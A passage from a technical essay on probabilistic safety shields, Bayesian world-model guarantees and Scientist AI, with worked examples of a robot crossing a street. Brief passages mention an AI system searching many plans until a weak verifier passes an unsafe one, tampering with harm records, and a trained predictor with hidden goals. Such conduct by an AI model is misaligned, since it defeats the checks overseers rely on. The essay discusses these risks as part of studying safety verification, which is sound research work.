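with $\beta = 1$ in every bad state. This is the dynamic program for the ordinary shield with a maximum added and no limit on the number of steps. An approximate solution is good enough as long as it errs upwards. Any $\beta$ that is at least as large as the right-hand side in every state is a valid limit on the risk, so a rough calculation can make the shield too strict but not unsafe.

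The shield's violation budget, which enforces the overall limit, must not rise on average even with the adversary's probabilities. Along with each action, the agent declares what budget it will have in each possible next state. A collision counts as a budget of 1. For a robot with budget $y$ that wants to cross a clear road, where the upper limit on the collision risk is $u$, the budget $y'$ left after a safe crossing must satisfy

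$$u + (1-u)\,y' \le y.$$

Suppose the true risk is 0.1% per crossing, the robot has a budget of 1% for its whole life, and the engineers' records contain as many collisions as one would expect. The robot can then make this many crossings:

| Crossings on record | Collisions on record | 95% interval for the risk | Crossings the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 1 |
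| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 9 |
| Exact risk known | – | 0.1% | 10 |

The difference between the last column and 10 is the shield's conservatism, which is the safe and useful behaviour the shield blocks because it cannot prove that behaviour safe. The first few thousand observations reduce this difference a great deal, and later ones reduce it much less.

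In return, the robot gets a guarantee about the real road. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities all lie inside the learned sets, then every policy that follows the shield keeps the true probability of a violation within the limit. The 5% chance that some interval is wrong applies to the whole model and doesn't grow as the robot keeps running.

Small errors still accumulate, but they now make the robot less useful instead of less safe. The adversary can pick the worst value at every step, so the calculated risk grows over a long run, and the shield blocks actions before that risk exceeds the limit. In the theorem that bounds how much reward can be lost to the shield, the important term is roughly $T\eta/(\kappa + T\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the largest error in the learned model, $T$ is a number of steps and $\kappa$ is how far the safest policy's risk is below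 the limit. For a robot that can always wait on the kerb, $\kappa$ is the full 1%. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the term reaches one half after only 100 steps, and the theorem then still guarantees safety but very little about deliveries.

The guarantee also protects against the selection effect. It covers all policies at once, so if the true probabilities lie in the sets, no search can find a policy that passes the check but breaks the limit. A verifier that tested each plan separately at 95% confidence would not prevent this, because an AI system could keep submitting plans until an unsafe one passed. This protection seems to me the most valuable part of the result for guaranteed-safe AI.

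Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield is close to optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe in the robust MDP, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because their two-branch counterexample works only when the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other branch. The declared budgets supply this information. An agent whose policy takes the fatal action only in the left branch can declare a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages to the permitted 50%, and the shield then enforces both budgets.

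In the experiments, though, a simple rule sets the budgets by adding the same amount to each next state's minimum. In the two-branch example, this rule would give both branches 50%, and the agent could take the fatal action only with probability one half. The tested shields are therefore somewhat stricter than the theory requires.

### Events that never appear in the data

The Clopper–Pearson interval for a collision never shrinks to exactly zero, however many times the robot crosses a clear road without trouble. If the model has 225 states, the adversary could give every state a small probability of coming next after any action, even states on the far side of the map, so the resulting shield would permit almost nothing.

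Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two ways round this, and both need knowledge that the data don't supply. The first assumes that the engineers know the model's graph, which shows the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The second assumes a known minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.001, the engineers can rule out further outcomes once they are confident that those already seen account for more than 99.9% of the total probability. If every trial has the same outcome, this takes 3,688 trials at 95% confidence for a single action, and ten times as many if the minimum is 0.0001.

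Engineers can often read the graph of possible transitions off the rules of a board game or the code of a computer program, but for a street they have to rely on someone's judgment. If they instead assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, and a car comes out of a hidden side street once in 10,000 crossings, they may confidently rule out the event that injures someone. Intervals therefore handle wrong probabilities well, but they handle missing transitions only if the graph or the assumed minimum is correct. They don't help with missing states, because a state that isn't in the model has no interval.

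### How robust shields performed in tests

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in two variants of each of three environments. In the first, an agent keeps a media buffer filled without using its fast connection too often. In the second, it crosses a 15-by-15 grid with bombs. The third is a version of Pacman with one ghost. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, built each shield at 95% confidence, and compared it with one shield that used plain estimates of the probabilities and another that used the true probabilities.

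The plain-estimate shield often broke the safety limit when it had small or moderate amounts of data, even while its agent earned high rewards, as in Pacman. The robust shields met the limit whenever the researchers could build them. With few samples, their agents earned less reward than they could have, but with more samples they came close to the agent whose shield was built on the true model.

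Sometimes the researchers couldn't build a robust shield at all. In the variant of Pacman where moves sometimes slip, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the limit against the adversary. The version that had to learn the graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could start. When engineers can't build a robust shield, they at least learn that they know too little, which they wouldn't learn from a plain-estimate shield.

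These tests fall far short of aircraft standards. Four of the six variants allow a violation probability of 50%, and standard Pacman allows 5%. The strictest limit is 1%, in a variant of the bomb grid where an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps. The researchers measured safety on 15 evaluation episodes and averaged the results over three random seeds. A policy with a violation rate of 2%, twice the strictest limit, would get through all 45 episodes without a violation about 40% of the time. The experiments illustrate the theorem and show how plain estimates can go wrong, but the main support for the robust shield's safety is the proof.

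The samples came from a simulator that the researchers could set to any state, including the square next to a bomb. At 20,000 samples for each of five actions in each of 225 states, the bomb grid would take 22.5 million simulated steps. For a real street, the samples would have to come from a traffic simulator or from records of real traffic. If they come from a simulator, the intervals describe the simulator, and the guarantee applies to the street only if the simulator is accurate.

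Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield purely from existing records. They assume a known graph and known unsafe states, and use Hoeffding's inequality to get intervals that, with 90% confidence, are all correct. They prove that if the intervals are correct, each permitted action is safe enough in the real environment, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like other shields that ignore past risk, theirs does not limit the total risk.

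They ran each experiment 1,000 times. In their largest environment, another version of Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses an icy grid full of holes, shielded policies trained on little data almost never fell in but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies didn't reach it either, and they took some unsafe actions. With more data, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The drawbacks of conservatism in these tests mostly disappeared with more data, which is encouraging, although the Frozen Lake grid has only 64 cells.

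### Learning while the shield is running

Without a simulator or old records, the agent has to collect the data itself, under a shield that starts with no data. The researchers have to decide what that first shield should permit.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, an early attempt, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start by permitting every action. They let the agent explore, learn a model's states and probabilities from what happens, build a shield from the estimated probabilities without allowing for error in them, and repeat. They aim to reduce violations during learning but don't promise a limit on them, because an agent in an unknown environment cannot avoid dangers it has not been told about.

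Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a known graph and a fixed environment, and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. They compare a robust shield, which uses the upper end of an action's risk interval, with an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it. The optimistic shield gives up the worst-case guarantee so that the agent can learn more.

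A robust shield blocks any action that nobody has tried, because the action's interval is very wide, and so the agent never gathers the data that would narrow it. The shield treats unfamiliar actions the same way as actions known to be dangerous. To let the agent explore, Brorholt and colleagues have it take a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield permits it. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes. But the unrestricted version leaves the agent without the shield's protection for about five actions in a 100-step episode.

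The experiments compared 21 configurations, each run 100 times, with an unshielded agent and with one whose shield was built on the true model. In most environments, the default robust shield had about as many violations during training as the shield built on the true model, a strong result given that it started with no data. The unshielded agent generally did worse, even though it was penalized for each violation. In a task called "gravity", where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes.

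However, the learned shield was much more restrictive. In the same task, the final policy under the default shield earned a reward of 8.3 and was unsafe in about 4% of episodes. With the true model, the shielded agent earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5%. Not knowing the probabilities reduced the agent's reward by more than half for roughly the same level of safety.

How far ahead the shield looks matters at least as much. In the "crossroads" task below, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip at any step.

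| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

All of these shields had a nominal risk limit of 5%. In gravity, nearly all of the reward is lost once the shield's lookahead reaches 200 steps.

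A robust shield wasn't always the safer choice, either. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, and Brorholt and colleagues found that optimistic shields could do better. Early in training, the agent settles on a mediocre route. Because it flies that route often, the intervals there narrow and the route starts to look safer than the alternatives. The robust shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a less familiar one is safer.

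The default shield gave the best practical results here, but it has no guarantee comparable to the theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, so none of this contradicts that theorem. The shield ignores past risk, and when no action meets the limit, it permits those closest to the safest one available. It mostly did this in the aircraft task. Its intervals come from a method that narrows them quickly but provides no stated confidence after a finite number of trials. Brorholt and colleagues also tried PAC intervals, which do provide that confidence, but the agent sometimes never collected enough data to make them useful.

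### Why larger environments are so much harder

Higher confidence takes few extra trials, but extra states take many, because each state and action needs its own trials. Suppose we describe a street with twenty true-or-false facts, such as whether it is raining and whether a bus is blocking the view. That makes about a million states, and each further fact would double the number. With two actions and an unknown graph, certifying every action at a 1% risk would take 3,195 clean trials for each state and action, or about 6.7 billion in total.

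Abstraction can cut this enormously, since the shield needs only the facts that affect safety. The Pacman game of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has up to $2^{28}$, or 268 million, arrangements of coins for every position of Pacman and the ghost. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the researchers drop them and are left with 4,624 states. But the abstraction is valid only if situations that share an abstract state carry the same risks. If engineers leave fog out of the model, 10,000 crossings in mixed weather will give them a narrow interval around the average risk of 0.1%. The true risk in fog, 1%, will be far outside that interval, and more data would only make the interval narrower.

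The intervals also assume that every trial draws from the same fixed probabilities. This assumption fails if the road layout changes or if drivers change their behaviour because of the robot. The 95% confidence then applies only to the street as it was before the change.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the adversary is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. It can choose the worst value independently for each state and action, and a different one each time the agent returns. Suppose engineers are unsure how well brakes work on wet roads. The answer depends on the tyres and is the same at every crossing in town, but the adversary may assume bad brakes at one crossing and good brakes at the next, whichever is worse for the robot. Linking the uncertain probabilities would prevent this, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that it makes the optimal policy NP-hard to compute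 in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The sets also don't show which values are likely, so a collision rate at the edge of an interval counts for as much as one in the middle.

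## Would a probability distribution over many world models do better?

A probability distribution over whole models can link uncertain probabilities to one another and show which values are likely, which the robust shield's intervals don't do. Each candidate model, or theory, describes the whole world and has a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the data so far. If one theory includes the claim that brakes are poor on every wet road in town, a single skid is evidence about every wet crossing there.

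Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach because machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. In principle, Bayesian induction solves the problem. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which we multiply by the probability of the observed data under that theory. We then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The exact calculation is usually far too large, so they propose approximations, such as neural networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their posterior weights.

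Whether a probability distribution over world models provides any guarantee depends on how the verifier uses the probabilities and on whether the true theory is among the candidates.

### Three theories about a side street

Suppose the engineers have three theories about the side street at the robot's crossing and give them equal prior weights. A human operator then steers the robot across 40 times without a collision.

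| Theory | Collision risk per crossing | Prior weight | Weight after 40 safe crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street is disused | 0.1% | 33.3% | 50.4% |
| A few residents use it | 0.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| It leads to a busy depot | 5% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The weighted average of the three risks is 0.6%, so a shield that limits the average risk to 1% permits the crossing. But if the depot theory is true, every crossing carries a 5% risk, and a shift of twenty crossings has a 64% chance of a collision.

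Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare a probability distribution over world models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates of the danger works if most of them agree with that member, but the average can be badly wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate is never lower than the correct member's, but using it would let members with very implausible theories veto actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore let a theory block an action only if the theory is plausible enough given the data.

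### The bound on harm

The first result is for independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. We multiply each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. At the crossing, the products are 0.0005, 0.0021 and 0.0034, so the shield uses the depot theory's prediction and blocks the action.

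The result requires a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one with a positive prior weight. The weight of the true theory then tends to 1 as data accumulate. Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm, so the rule never underestimates the risk from then on. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and engineers can't tell from the weights whether the true theory has the largest one yet.

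A robot's observations are rarely independent, because what it has seen affects when it crosses. For dependent data, a theory is a distribution over whole sequences of observations, so it can also describe a world that changes over time. The proof uses the fact that, if $\tau^*$ is the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then limits how far the weight can ever fall. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

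$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \delta\, P(\tau^*) \quad \text{at every time } t,$$

where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$ and $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory.

The second rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always on this shortlist, so the highest risk that any shortlisted theory predicts is at least the true risk.

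For 95% confidence at the crossing, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/3$, or about 0.0167. With $\alpha = 0.016$, the depot theory is still on the shortlist after 40 safe crossings, and the shield blocks the action. If the crossings continue without a collision, each rule eventually permits the robot to cross by itself:

| Rule | Safe crossings needed | Chance of such a record if the depot theory is true |
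|---|---|---|
| Average | 22 | 32% |
| Largest product | 50 | 8% |
| Shortlist at 95% confidence | 71 | 3% |

A robust shield would need 368 safe crossings to meet the same risk limit. The shortlist needs fewer because the engineers assume that the risk is exactly 0.1%, 0.5% or 5%. If they add a fourth theory with a risk of 2% and weight all four equally, the shortlist needs about 210.

The shortlist bound holds at all times and for every action the agent might consider, so, like the robust shield's guarantee, it still holds if an AI system searches thousands of plans for one that passes. But it limits the risk of only one action at a time, so the permitted risks still add up across actions.

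### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent had ten actions, each described by ten random binary digits that it could see. Ten hidden binary digits determined the average reward of every action, so there were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate theories, all with equal prior weights. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a set threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended.

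The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, comparing the two cautious rules with the plain average and with a "cheating" rule that knew the true theory. With a strict limit on the risk per step, the average caused no deaths. With looser limits it caused many, and it generally earned less than the cheating rule. With a limit of 10%, even the cheating rule often let the agent die, since 25 actions at a 10% risk each are fatal 93% of the time.

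The shortlist rule's results depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The largest-product rule was also very conservative, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

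Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only at the cautious end of the range, where $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, and gives no guarantee if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. At large values of $\alpha$, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment tests how useful the rules are when that premise holds, but not whether it holds in practice.

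### Theories that the data cannot rule out

Choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory. This is easy with three theories, but a general AI system would need a huge range of them. A common choice is to consider every theory that a computer program can express and to halve the prior weight for each additional bit of program length. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior weight is $2^{-100}$, and 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. A hundred bits is only about a dozen letters, so a real theory of traffic would be much longer and have a far smaller weight.

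With such a small $\alpha$, the shortlist contains some very odd theories. For example, a theory could agree with the true one about everything observed so far but add that pressing a certain untested button on the robot kills somebody. If this addition takes 20 extra bits to describe, the theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, and that ratio stays the same however much other data arrives. The theory therefore stays on the shortlist, and the shield blocks the button, until somebody presses it.

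Raising $\alpha$ above a millionth would eventually remove the odd theory, but the 95% guarantee would then hold only if the true theory's prior weight were above 0.00002. Bengio and colleagues list this over-caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would supply data about actions the agent isn't allowed to try.

Keeping theories that the data can't separate is sometimes useful. Suppose that under one theory the system must avoid harm, and under another it must avoid only recorded harm. They make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data alone can't show which one the engineers meant. With a small enough $\alpha$, both stay on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the shield can block a first attempt to tamper.

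### When none of the theories is right

Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the only two theories under consideration put the risk at 30% and 70%, and both start with equal weight. Each harmless outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% theory by 7/3, and each harmful outcome divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore swing back and forth forever, as Bengio and colleagues show for a similar pair of theories. At times, each theory looks almost certain.

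For 95% confidence, the engineers would set $\alpha$ just below 0.025. After 100 trials, there is a 31% chance that only the 30% theory is left on the shortlist, in which case the rule underestimates the risk. If the trials continue, this is certain to happen at some point. The theorem's 5% limit doesn't apply because the true theory has no prior weight.

The weights only compare theories with one another, so they can't show when all the theories are bad. A separate check of the predictions would probably reveal the problem here, since harmful outcomes would occur far more often than the 30% theory predicts. The check would take much longer to reveal it if the harm were rare.

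Bengio and colleagues note that if the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to it in relative entropy, which are those that predict the data best on average. These theories can still predict harm poorly, so having one theory close to the truth may not be enough. Suppose the robot's road is clear after half its waits and each crossing carries a 2% risk of collision. One theory is right about the traffic but puts the collision risk at 0.1%. The other is right about collisions but says the road is clear after 70% of waits.

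After 1,000 waits and 1,000 crossings, there is a more than 99% chance that the first theory has more weight than the second, typically by a factor of around $10^{20}$. This happens because waits provide plenty of evidence about traffic, while collisions are rare. The second theory is better about safety, but it has lost almost all its weight because of an error that hardly matters for safety. The bound can be useful without the exact truth only if a theory that is close to the truth *about harm* keeps enough weight.

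### Sets of probability distributions

A theory that makes fewer claims is less likely to be wrong. A verifier can use the theory that "the collision risk is at most 5%, and the traffic may do anything", even though it contains no exact probabilities. Mathematically, this theory is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The interval sets in a robust MDP are a special case of credal sets.

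Such sets represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability distribution can express. Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme to have a common modelling language that covers both Knightian and Bayesian uncertainty, and the programme aims to extend verification from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic" models. Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme (2024) combines the two kinds of uncertainty in an example where the probability of harm must stay below a limit under every one of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. The example uses probabilities for what happens under each condition, but not for which condition is the real one.

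Credal sets would help in both examples where the true theory was missing. If a theory gives the risk as "between 30% and 70%", that range includes the true value of 50%, and a shield that uses the upper end will not underestimate it. In the crossing example, a theory that doesn't cover traffic can't lose weight for predicting traffic badly. Bengio and colleagues also hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, so no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

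The truth must still lie inside one of the sets. If the collision risk is 2% and no candidate set includes a risk above 0.5%, the verifier will underestimate it. But if a set contains every possibility, the verifier will block everything. Learning also becomes harder, because the usual Bayesian formula needs a single probability for the data and a set gives a range.

Researchers have begun to study this learning problem in bandits. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces the reward distribution with a credal set and proves limits on how much the agent loses while it learns, but leaves open when an algorithm can achieve these limits efficiently. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the agent must learn which credal set describes its environment. Its performance is compared with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, so some hypothesis must still be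 true, although it can now be a partial description. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related theory to reinforcement learning. That theory also judges choices by their worst-case expected value.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's follow-up is a proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Both are Bayesian, and the system is meant to have no goals of its own. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it.

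*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest mathematical account of this approach so far. In it, a neural network called the Predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish established facts from records of what people have claimed, so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

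Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

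This guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. It therefore works like the rule that would have let the robot cross after 22 safe crossings, and the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. A stricter threshold makes the guardrail more cautious, but a theory with little weight still has little influence, however much harm it predicts.

The new safety theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training does not reward, but they acknowledge that neither can be computed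 directly in practice.

For example, they imagine a chatbot guardrail that must make 10,000 specific errors to cause a large-scale harm. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them occur is $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence. I don't think the number is much comfort, because one mistaken belief about vulnerable users could cause thousands of these errors at once.

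The theorem's main limitation for the problem of wrong world models is that it measures danger by the posterior, not by the real world. If the posterior underestimates a hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor will underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question. They also have to assume, or check separately, that a guardrail using the exact posterior keeps the total risk over a long run acceptable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

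A correct theory must still be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which can express every known scientific model. This makes it much more plausible that the candidates include a correct theory, but a long theory starts with a tiny weight and will barely affect an average until the data strongly favour it.

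Scientist AI is also far from finished. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

### Choosing between a robust shield and many theories

| | Robust shield | Shortlist of theories |
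|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The states and possible transitions are right, and the probabilities are fixed | The true theory is a candidate, with a known minimum prior weight |
| What an observation teaches | The risk of one action in one state | Anything that the theories link to it |
| Why it becomes too cautious | Intervals are wide where data are scarce, and the worst values can all occur together | Alarming theories survive because no data contradict them |
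| What goes unnoticed | A missing state | A missing true theory |

The shortlist can need much less data, which matters when there are millions of states. If wet brakes work the same way everywhere under every theory, a few hundred tests on one road can replace tests at every crossing. But the results are only as reliable as that shared assumption. If brakes also depend on the road surface and none of the theories allows for it, the shortlist may allow a dangerous crossing that a robust shield would have blocked for lack of data there.

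For a small system such as a file-system sandbox, engineers can often check the list of states and transitions directly, so the robust shield's assumptions are easier to defend. For a street, neither approach's assumptions are easy to check, but a broad collection of theories at least allows for changing conditions and for several explanations of the same data. Engineers could also combine the two by making each theory a robust MDP. The truth would then only have to lie within one of the sets, but the verifier would have to guard against the worst case in every theory on the shortlist, so it would probably block even more actions.

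## Do the guarantees survive when the world model is a neural network?

Robust shields and shortlists of theories both start from written descriptions, such as a list of states and possible transitions or a set of candidate theories. A robot that sees the street through a camera has no such description, so its world model would probably be a neural network that learns from recorded images to predict what happens next. A general AI system would need networks like this for much of what it deals with.

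A shield's guarantee holds even if the agent is a neural network, but it is harder to establish when the world model is one too. Researchers can still prove theorems about such shields, but these either assume the world model is accurate to a degree that nobody can check or guarantee much less than the theorems for finite models.

### Counting bad futures

In approximate model-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the hand-written model with DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model from images. One of its networks compresses the images seen so far into a list of numbers, called the latent state. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Engineers don't have to describe how the environment works, but an expert must label which situations in the training data are unsafe.

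In the 2023 version, the shield goes through these steps before each action:

1. It takes the current latent state and the action that the agent proposes.
2. It simulates 512 futures in which the agent takes that action and then follows its usual policy. The world model predicts the first 15 steps, and two further networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost of what comes after, up to step 30.
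3. It counts the futures that contain no violation.
4. If these make up at least 99% of the total, the agent may act. Otherwise a backup policy takes over.

The backup policy is one more network. It learns inside the world model to avoid violations, and it ignores reward.

### What the theorem assumes

Fix the agent's policy, and let $T(\cdot \mid s)$ be the true distribution of the next state after $s$ and $\hat T(\cdot \mid s)$ the model's distribution. The theorem for the learned model requires that

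$$D_{TV}\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s),\, \hat T(\cdot\mid s)\bigr) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance and $n$ is the number of steps. The limit shrinks with $n$ because errors accumulate. If the condition holds, then

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated futures are enough to estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$.

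With the $\varepsilon$ of 0.09 used in the Atari experiments, 512 futures give each check only 75% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 911. More computing power can provide the extra futures, but there is no similar fix for the condition on the model. In the 2024 version, for continuous environments, the Kullback–Leibler divergence must be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state, which is 0.0000045 for the same settings. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space well enough.

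When an agent sees only images, the guarantees also require its latent state to keep all the information in past images about the true state of the environment. The error in predicting latent states is then an upper limit on the error in predicting true ones. Training DreamerV3 reduces the error in latent states, and Goodall and Belardinelli rely on this "in the hope that" their theorems then apply.

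Nobody can confirm that hope by examining the network, because it contains only its own probabilities for what comes next, not the true ones. Engineers would have to observe the same situation many times to estimate the true probabilities, and a camera on a street almost never records the same situation twice.

The theorem needs a limit on the error in every state, including those the agent has never visited, but the training error is an average over the situations in the data. The relevant part of the training error also compares the latent state the system predicted with the one the same system computes after the next image arrives. If both leave out a distant cyclist, the omission does not increase this error. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its images, which counteracts such omissions, but leaving out a cyclist who covers ten pixels has little effect on the quality of the reconstruction.

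The theorem doesn't cover the other networks either. One of them predicts which latent states count as violations, and the safety critics supply half of the 30-step lookahead. The backup policy is safe only if its training succeeded.

### Results in games and simulated robots

In each of five Atari games, with one run of 10 million steps per game, the shielded agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3. In Kung Fu Master, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936, and the best score went up. In the racing game Enduro, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and two agents without any world model did better. The shielded agent in Enduro averaged 0.4 violations per 30 steps, although the nominal limit on the chance of even one violation in that span was 10%. Early training, when the model was still poor, accounts for some of the excess, and crashes may come in clusters.

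The 2024 tests used Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The agents saw 64-by-64-pixel images. Goodall and Belardinelli compared shielded agents, which also received a simple penalty for violations, with a DreamerV3 agent that had only an adaptive penalty. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Violations, with shield | Violations, penalty only | Reward, with shield | Reward, penalty only |
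|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

These were good results for their time, but the shielded agents still broke the rules in 1% to 2% of frames during training. The shield also worked badly without the penalty, because the agent kept steering through a hazard toward the goal and the backup policy kept taking over to brake.

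Some later shields depend on something other than an accurate world model. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use no world model in *ProSh*. A learned critic estimates the future cost of each action, and they prove a limit on the expected cost during training that depends only on the accuracy of the backup policy's critic. Like a world model's accuracy, a critic's accuracy depends on the real environment, so engineers still can't determine it by inspecting the network.

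### A shield with error bars

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, which widens as the prediction gets farther from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one Gaussian process for each number in the system's state to predict how that number will change in the next step.

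Engineers must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. Before each action, the shield calculates where the system could end up if the agent acts once and the backup controller then takes over. This gives an ellipsoid for each later step, which should contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99.999%. The agent may act if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. As in *RECREG*, the risks allowed at each step must add up to no more than the limit for the whole run.

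The ellipsoids come from a formula, so the shield can check for very small risks without simulating futures. A shield that relied on simulation would need about 460,000 futures without a violation, for each action, to confirm with 99% confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000.

This guarantee, too, holds only if the true next state stays within a fixed multiple of the error bars, small changes in state or action have limited effects, and the uncertainty stays roughly bell-shaped. Engineers can test these conditions quite well for a pole balancing on a cart.

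In all ten test tasks, the final shielded agents had no violations over five runs, which is better than the theoretical minimum safety rate of 90% to 99%. Some violations occurred early in training, before the error bars were reliable. On one obstacle course, an unshielded agent that was only penalized for violations scored 34.2 points to the shielded agent's 22.9, but it was unsafe in every episode.

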